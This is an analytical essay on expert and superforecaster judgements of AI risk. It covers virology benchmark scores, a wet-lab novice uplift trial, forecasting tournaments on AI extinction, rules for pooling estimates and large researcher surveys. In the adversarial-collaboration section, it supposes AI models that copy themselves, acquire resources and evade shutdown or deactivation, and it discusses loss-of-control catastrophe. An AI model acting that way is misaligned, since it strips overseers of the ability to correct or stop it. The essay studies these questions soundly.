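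The condition relied on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions from the non-profit SecureBio about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts of the test SecureBio gave them, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the test as substantially more informative about real danger than two other common biology benchmarks, partly because it targets tacit knowledge, the practical skills people usually learn by working in a lab.

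In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of top virologists on a virology troubleshooting test. After seeing this estimate, the institute worked with SecureBio to find out how close models were to that level. The median respondent had expected a model to reach it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

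Whether o3 met the condition exactly is debatable, because results depend on which questions a model takes. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists, but on the text-only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer describes a newer model, warns against treating a text-only score as a score on the whole test, since 172 of the 279 questions in its version need images. The issue matters less now, because the latest models score 55% to 61%, level with teams of top virologists, according to the Hindustan Times.

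So the panel's timing was wrong by more than five years. This doesn't show whether the panel's risk estimate was right, because the test didn't directly measure how often epidemics follow.

The 0.3% was an estimate for 2028, made by people who thought the models were years away from matching virologists. If a match matters as much as they said, that estimate was too low from the start, and what changed during the year was how much people knew about the models. The forecasts therefore do not show that the risk is now 1.5%, or support the report in TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago".

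An expert should also adopt her conditional figure only if the test result is all she has learned, and if she had the right sort of model in mind when she gave the figure. Someone who expects AI to match virologists on the test in the 2030s, and is asked to suppose that it happens in early 2026, will probably imagine AI that has improved quickly at everything. The model that actually matched them may have been much weaker at other tasks, in which case 1.5% is too high for that model. But people who underestimated the models on this test may also underestimate how much the models could help an attacker.

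### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

A model's own score doesn't show what a beginner can do with the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on this question, using tasks that people can do at a computer. On the virology test, beginners with language models averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners who had only the internet. That is a large uplift, the word researchers use for the improvement a person gets from an AI system's help, and it put the beginners slightly above the experts' 22%. Across all the benchmarks, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The headline figure of 4.16 times compares odds, which makes the effect look a little larger than a comparison of percentages would.)

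The advantage largely disappeared in a real laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of beginners with language models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

That phrase means only that chance alone could easily have produced a gap like the one observed, not that the models made no difference. With five completions in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed thirteen, or 17%, to reach significance at the usual 5% level on the researchers' main test. Models that doubled a beginner's chances would produce about ten completions in a group of that size, and the difference would usually still not have been significant. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models that cut the chance of success by three quarters and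 with models that more than double it. Evidence of no effect would be a narrow interval around 1, which would have required far more participants or much easier tasks.

Partial results suggest a modest benefit. On one core task, keeping human cells alive over several generations, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes one significant result less surprising, and leaving out people with poor attendance can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The 22 steps aren't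 independent evidence either, because anyone who reaches a task's last step has already passed the earlier ones.

The researchers' pooled estimate, a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, is also modest, and they chose that analysis after seeing the data. Its interval includes no effect, but indicates that mid-2025 models are very unlikely to have increased the chance of success on such a task fivefold.

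### What the experts had predicted for the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median predictions for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With language models |
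|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who ran the trial had also been too optimistic. When they decided how many participants to recruit, they assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people in each group would have been enough.

The trial was too small to show whether the models help, but it was large enough to refute most of these forecasts. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer of 77 people succeeding would have been less than one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about 1 in 280.

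The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, which is surprising given their expertise. Perhaps they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, since their error was mostly in overestimating how often beginners would succeed, with or without a language model. Their two medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, the smallest relative improvement in the table, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. Hong and colleagues estimated almost the same improvement as the virologists for the core tasks, using a pooled model (1.32 times, with a wide interval).

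Ranking the groups on one result is risky. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order in only a little over three quarters of the samples. Since almost nobody in the trial succeeded, anyone who habitually gave low numbers would also have scored well.

### Whether the estimates of risk moved

The same 77 people also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

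This survey took place after August 2025, when models had already matched the virologists. If these forecasters had shared the earlier panel's view of what a match would mean, their median should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the earlier panel's median when that panel thought a match was years away, even though these forecasters were considering a slightly broader event.

One possible explanation is that the two panels contained different people. Another is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had strengthened their safeguards during 2025, after concluding that they could no longer rule out their models helping novices. The earlier panel had predicted that safeguards would bring the risk most of the way back down. People may also overestimate in advance how much a piece of evidence will change their views. Two medians aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they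 are a reason not to treat the 1.5% as what experts believed once the condition had come true, which is roughly how TIME treated it.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small given that the result had surprised most of them, but it is reasonable if they thought the risk comes mainly from accidents or from people with more skill than the trial's participants.

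Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of future trials would change their estimates. If a repeat found that 25% of beginners succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The earlier panel had gone as high as 1.5% based on a written test. Some of that gap must come from differences between the panels, but experts who have seen how loosely test scores and laboratory results are connected also seem to raise their estimates less readily.

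The forecasters also agreed much more closely in the second survey. By then they had seen each other's answers as well as the trial's results, so their closer agreement is weak evidence that they had become more accurate.

### Newer models and the next trial

The trial's result will go out of date sooner if the beginners failed because of bad advice than if they lacked manual skill. A better chatbot will give better advice, but it won't help much with manual skill.

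Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks included a planning step done entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who reached this step had asked for the right materials. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with about 21% based on the original count.

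The models had often given wrong advice at this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the finding weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that a lack of hands-on skill protects us however good the models become.

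Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's models helped biologists with doctorates write better plans for complex virology experiments in less time, although every plan contained an error that would have made it fail. Researchers still lack good data on how much the models help trained people in a laboratory.

Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of beginners with language models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. For 2026, the middle half of their answers ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters guessed five times too high for the first trial and may now be staying too close to its result.

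## Tournaments on extinction risk in which experts did not converge

Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates of the risk in the biology surveys, but they disagree widely on whether AI will wipe out humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to narrow this disagreement by having them debate the question, with little success.

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, which need not kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also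 more pessimistic than superforecasters about every other possible cause of extinction, but the difference was most pronounced for AI.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Teams competed for cash prizes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the reasoning behind the format, which was that experts know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, so they ought to converge on good predictions if they talk to each other. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

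The prizes may not have helped much on the questions that divided people most, because no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a prize for correctly predicting survival could not be paid until 2100.

Critics offered other explanations. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that the teams lost interest over the months. If these critics were right, a longer discussion among better-informed people should have narrowed the gap.

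### Two months of organised disagreement

The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the search for them began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

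Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and had a video call with a member of the other group every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each person had to summarise the other's position.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stays below a million or its annual output below $1 trillion. The estimates changed as follows:

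| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so their 20% doesn't represent AI experts in general. The typical AI expert in the earlier tournament gave 3%, though that figure covered only extinction.

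Even the small convergence in the medians partly reflects outside events. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, which is how the group's median could rise while its mean fell.

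Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides failed to converge. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But the sceptics' summary of the concerned view left out one argument on the concerned side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own case relied on the reverse argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Six conditions that each hold with 80% probability will all hold only 26% of the time, whether they are conditions for disaster or for survival. Counting steps therefore can't resolve the disagreement until the two sides agree on what happens by default, and they didn't. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents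 after humans arrived.

Despite their different headline figures, the groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic thought it 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant thought it 88% likely. But they disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

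The concerned put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They agreed partly because the question was broader and also counted a halving of the population and very low human well-being as bad outcomes. But a somewhat broader question didn't produce agreement by itself. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

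It isn't unusual for people to finish an adversarial collaboration with their main view intact. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had taken part in one described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How much a question about 2030 could settle

Evidence might lead people to agree even if argument doesn't. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Nearly all were about events before 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was. Those two estimates, together with the participant's overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe, determine the probability of catastrophe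 if the answer is no.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The value of the question to her is the amount of uncertainty she can expect it to remove. Their figures match the standard measure of uncertainty from information theory,

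H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. At present Alice's uncertainty is H(0.20) = 0.217. Once she knows the answer, it will on average be

0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.213

The question is therefore worth about 0.0045 to her, or 2% of the 0.217 she would gain from perfect foresight. Even the questions that did best with the concerned group were worth only about that much to its median member. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

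A question can be informative to two people and still drive them further apart. So they also calculated, for every pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, how much the answer would be likely to reduce their disagreement. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Its effect on the middle-ranking pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, looks like this:

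| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a positive finding 15% likely and Yael thought it 31.5% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22.17%, which makes the expected gap

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

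or about 1.0 less than now. Their published figure is 1.22 points. The difference seems to arise because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, found that it would shrink by 5.35%, and took that percentage off the 22.7 points. On either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

Even that small reduction depends on how one combines Yael's and Blake's estimates of the chance of a positive finding. A consistent person can't expect her own opinion to rise or fall on average, since otherwise she should change it now. Blake's opinion hardly moves whatever the testers find, so the expected gap is still 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is right. It falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right, because the testers are then more likely to find nothing, which would make Yael worry less. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's estimate.

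The answers to other questions would probably widen the gap. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley's estimate of 30% would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's estimate of 0.0000001% would not change. For each group as a whole, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this was the question about alignment researchers, and for the sceptics it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

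No single question is likely to change the sceptics' estimates much. By the same consistency check as in the biology forecasts, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise her estimate to 1%. Several surprising answers together might have a larger effect, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

### Combining 0.12% and 20%

A government that wants one number from these two groups has to pool their estimates, and the answer depends heavily on the method. Take the final medians, 0.12% and 20%. The mean is 10.06%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0012 and 0.25. It then multiplies the two, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability:

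√(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, and 0.0173 / 1.0173 = 1.7%

A weighted mean gives one side's estimate more influence.

| Rule | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10.1% |
| Mean, with three times the weight on the sceptics | 5.1% |
| Mean, with three times the weight on the concerned | 15.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |

The panel's median and mean estimates differed a lot. At the end of the project, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 estimates was 2.2%, while the mean was about 12%.

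The mean is the right choice if you think that one of the two groups understands AI correctly but have no idea which. Each estimate then has a 50% chance of being right, so the risk is the average of 0.12% and 20%, or 10.06%. Ord and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed. The drawback is that the lower estimate barely affects the mean. If the sceptics' estimate had been over a thousand times lower, at 0.0001%, the mean would have fallen only from 10.06% to 10.00%.

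With the geometric mean of odds, the same change would reduce the result from 1.7% to 0.05%. Under this rule, a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% counts as large, which suits rare events. The rule also gives the same result whether estimates are pooled before or after they are updated on new evidence. Suppose everyone learns something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptics should then move to 1.2% and the concerned to 71%. Pooling these new estimates with the geometric mean of odds gives 15%, and so does updating the old pooled figure of 1.7%. With the mean, pooling the new estimates gives 36%, while updating the old pooled figure gives 53%.

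A defender of the mean can fairly reply that the concerned group should get more weight once the evidence arrives, because they thought it more likely than the sceptics did. With the weights adjusted accordingly, you get 53% whether you average the forecasts before or after updating on the evidence.

The geometric mean of odds also lets one very confident person outweigh everybody else. Pooling Claire's 0.0000001% with an estimate of 20% gives less than 0.002%, and a single estimate of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero. This is a serious weakness for extinction risk, because stated probabilities that small are the least trustworthy.

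The median protects against outliers and slips, such as the typing error that one sceptic corrected during the project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of participants' forecasts in the tournament was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation (a unit based on how much individual scores vary). But the median works badly when a panel has two camps, because the organisers can in effect determine the answer by choosing whom to invite. If eleven people say 0.12% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.12%, but replacing one member of the first camp with someone from the second raises it to 20%.

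Another approach is to give more weight to people who have been accurate before. The best-known version is the classical model of the mathematician Roger Cooke. Analysts ask each expert "seed" questions from her field, to which they know the answers and she doesn't. For each question she gives a low, a middle and a high figure, which she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true answer. Over twenty questions, about one true answer should fall below her low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high figure. If six fall outside her low-to-high ranges, she has been overconfident.

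The analysts then calculate how probable a mismatch at least as large as hers would be if she were perfectly calibrated. They multiply this probability by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so that she can't score well by giving uselessly wide ones. The product determines her weight, and an expert with very poor calibration gets none. This method rewards demonstrated skill over reputation, which is a strong argument for it where good seed questions exist. For extinction, it is hard to find seed questions on which a good score would show that an expert's forecasts for 2100 deserve trust.

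The alternative is to publish the estimates without pooling them. Neither group's median was 1.7% or 10%, and a reader who sees only one of those numbers cannot tell that the panel split into two groups. Publishing the spread also lets readers apply their own weights. The main objection is that decision-makers must still weigh the two views, and may do so less carefully than the researchers would have.

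How much this matters depends on the decision, leaving aside whether such numbers should guide policy at all. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 5%, the mean is high enough to justify it but the geometric mean of odds is not. If it is worth taking above 0.1%, both groups' medians exceed the threshold, so there is no need to pool. One participant similarly saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. Another, on the sceptical side, said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The most useful report would therefore give both medians, the full range and the rule used to produce any pooled figure.

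### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to believe

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, so the institute could compare the groups' accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

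Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The participants' median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The institute reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

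| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters. Both groups have underestimated some AI progress in these surveys too.

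The four outcomes in the table are only limited evidence that the experts deserve more trust than the superforecasters about AI, including about extinction. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models lies behind all four, so the weight of the evidence is much closer to that of a single question.

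Perhaps experts led on the AI questions simply because they expect their own field to advance quickly, a tendency that hurt them on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Using only the AI questions as seed questions would therefore give the experts more weight, and using only the climate questions would give the superforecasters more. Using all 38 would give the two groups nearly equal weights, so a weighted mean would be close to the unweighted one.

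The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so nobody can cite the tournament as evidence that the better forecasters agree with them. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because the participants' scores came from only 38 questions, and on many of those it was enough to predict that nothing would happen.

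There is little other evidence of how far ahead people can forecast well. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a large forecasting project, part of the superforecasters' track record, in which questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. They also cite a study of 25-year forecasts, in which experts beat simple extrapolation on at least some types of question but were much less accurate than they were over periods of up to two years. The year 2100 was 77 years away when the adversarial collaboration took place.

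A narrower argument for learning from the short-run results is more convincing. Some sceptics gave low estimates partly because they thought dangerous AI would arrive too late to cause extinction by 2100. One of them, under the alias James, said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. If AI is progressing faster than such sceptics expected, they have a reason to raise their estimates for this century, regardless of who forecasts better. How far they should raise them is unclear, because the results don't bear on their other reasons for giving low estimates, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the likelihood that people would respond in time.

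More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

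## Large expert surveys and the headlines drawn from them

The tournament and the adversarial collaboration took weeks or months of each participant's time. A survey reaches far more people and can take each of them as little as 15 minutes. Many of the figures that newspapers quote for what "AI experts" believe about catastrophe come from surveys. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what the question was, how the answers were distributed and who chose to reply.

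### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025, of 272 people who work on the harms of AI. The researchers emailed experts from their own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, posted a form where anyone could volunteer, and approached others through professional networks. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people invited by email or nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the participants, apparently about 109, came by other routes, for which a response rate can't be calculated.

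The study covered 24 risks, from biased decisions to AI that pursues its own goals. Participants gave probabilities only for risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to address them.

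The press reported that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. This matches the paper, which uses "at least 10%" in some places and "more than 10%" in others. That result assumes business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the mitigations brief and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

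These percentages are averages across the raters. For the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual, they are:

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
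| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

The intervals are easy to misread. They show how far the mean might move if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar experts, and they are much narrower than the disagreement among the experts themselves. The last column is a rough estimate of that disagreement, worked back from the intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For dangerous capabilities, that gives

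(9.5 / 3.92) × √120 = 27 points

(This assumes that everyone who claimed knowledge of the risk rated it. If a fifth of them didn't, the figure is 24.)

All five standard deviations are larger than the means. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority of very high answers must be pulling the averages up. Suppose a fifth of the experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 75% and the rest put it at 8%. This would produce roughly the published mean and the implied spread, so "experts judged the risk to be more than 10%" needn't mean that most of them did. Other patterns would also fit, and anyone can check the actual distribution in the data that Saeri and colleagues have released.

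Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures for the 18 risks, because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but only if the risks were independent. Some of the risks also overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so a single disaster may appear in several of the 18 figures.

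### What counted as a catastrophe

A harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or the worst level of damage in any of eight other areas, including privacy, the environment and democratic norms. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths implies a price of $100,000 per death. Judged by deaths alone, a disaster that killed 900,000 people would be "severe", one level below catastrophic.

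The loss needn't come from a single event, because the experts were rating harm over five years. One of them wrote that even with mitigations it would be a struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion, the bottom of the catastrophic range. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the questions pointed out that some risks already do more damage than that. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI.

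Experts who give the same 10% chance of catastrophe can believe very different things. One might think there is a 9.9% chance of enormous losses from fraud and a 0.1% chance of an engineered plague, while another might assign the whole 10% to the plague. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing plagues couldn't tell these two answers apart.

The definition explains much of why these figures are so much higher than the tournament's. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of about 800 million people, and Saeri and colleagues give its estimates for 2030 as 0.01% to 0.35%. They add that their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. But the question they cite is about AI causing either 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion, so rough agreement with it is little evidence about the chance of a million deaths.

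Their claim that many frameworks would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" has a similar weakness. The two frameworks they cite are American guidelines on dam safety, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to a category that includes purely financial losses.

The Australian news site IDM reported the definition of catastrophe fairly, including the deaths, the financial losses and the damage to democracy or privacy. But its article opened with "a very real risk" of "an international catastrophe" within five years, which it attributed to a panel of 272 experts. No probability in the study came from 272 people, and none was for catastrophe from AI as a whole. IDM also wrote that an earlier tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 3%. That was the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was much lower. The paper describes the tournament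 the same way, so the journalist isn't to blame for this omission.

### Asking AI researchers about extinction

Saeri and colleagues recruited people who study AI's harms. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, whatever they work on. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

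The best-known question asks how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one of three versions at random. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for the version limited to the next hundred years, and 10% for the version that asked only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI.

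A catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI, so it should not get a higher probability than catastrophe from AI in general. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so it is unlikely that those asked about loss of control were simply more worried. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods draws a more favourable conclusion. Every respondent also answered a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, and the median was again 5%. AI Impacts takes the similarity of the four medians as a sign that the result is robust. The similarity does show that the 5% doesn't depend on one particular wording. But if people give about the same answer with or without a time limit, they may be expressing a feeling that the risk is small but real more than estimating a quantity. AI Impacts' *What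 do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* acknowledges that another group of researchers got 2% from a similar question.

AI Impacts conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%, and that the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

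The doubling of the median may not reflect a large change of opinion. In 2023, between a third and a half of respondents, depending on the question, had already told AI Impacts that the risk was 10% or more. If most people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as that share passes one half. The results were also 21 months old when they appeared, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

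Wording had a much bigger effect on the survey's questions about timing. Portfolio reports that respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that every occupation will be automated by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers to two such similar questions are 56 years apart.

Headline writers tend to drop the words "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, for instance, reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI "will cause human extinction". Nobody can tell how much of the 5% was for extinction, because the question didn't separate it from disempowerment. A respondent who expected humans to survive under the permanent control of machines would have included that outcome in their estimate.

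Survey results can also reappear as apparently new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models AI Impacts' question. It cautions that the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts.

### Percentages and odds

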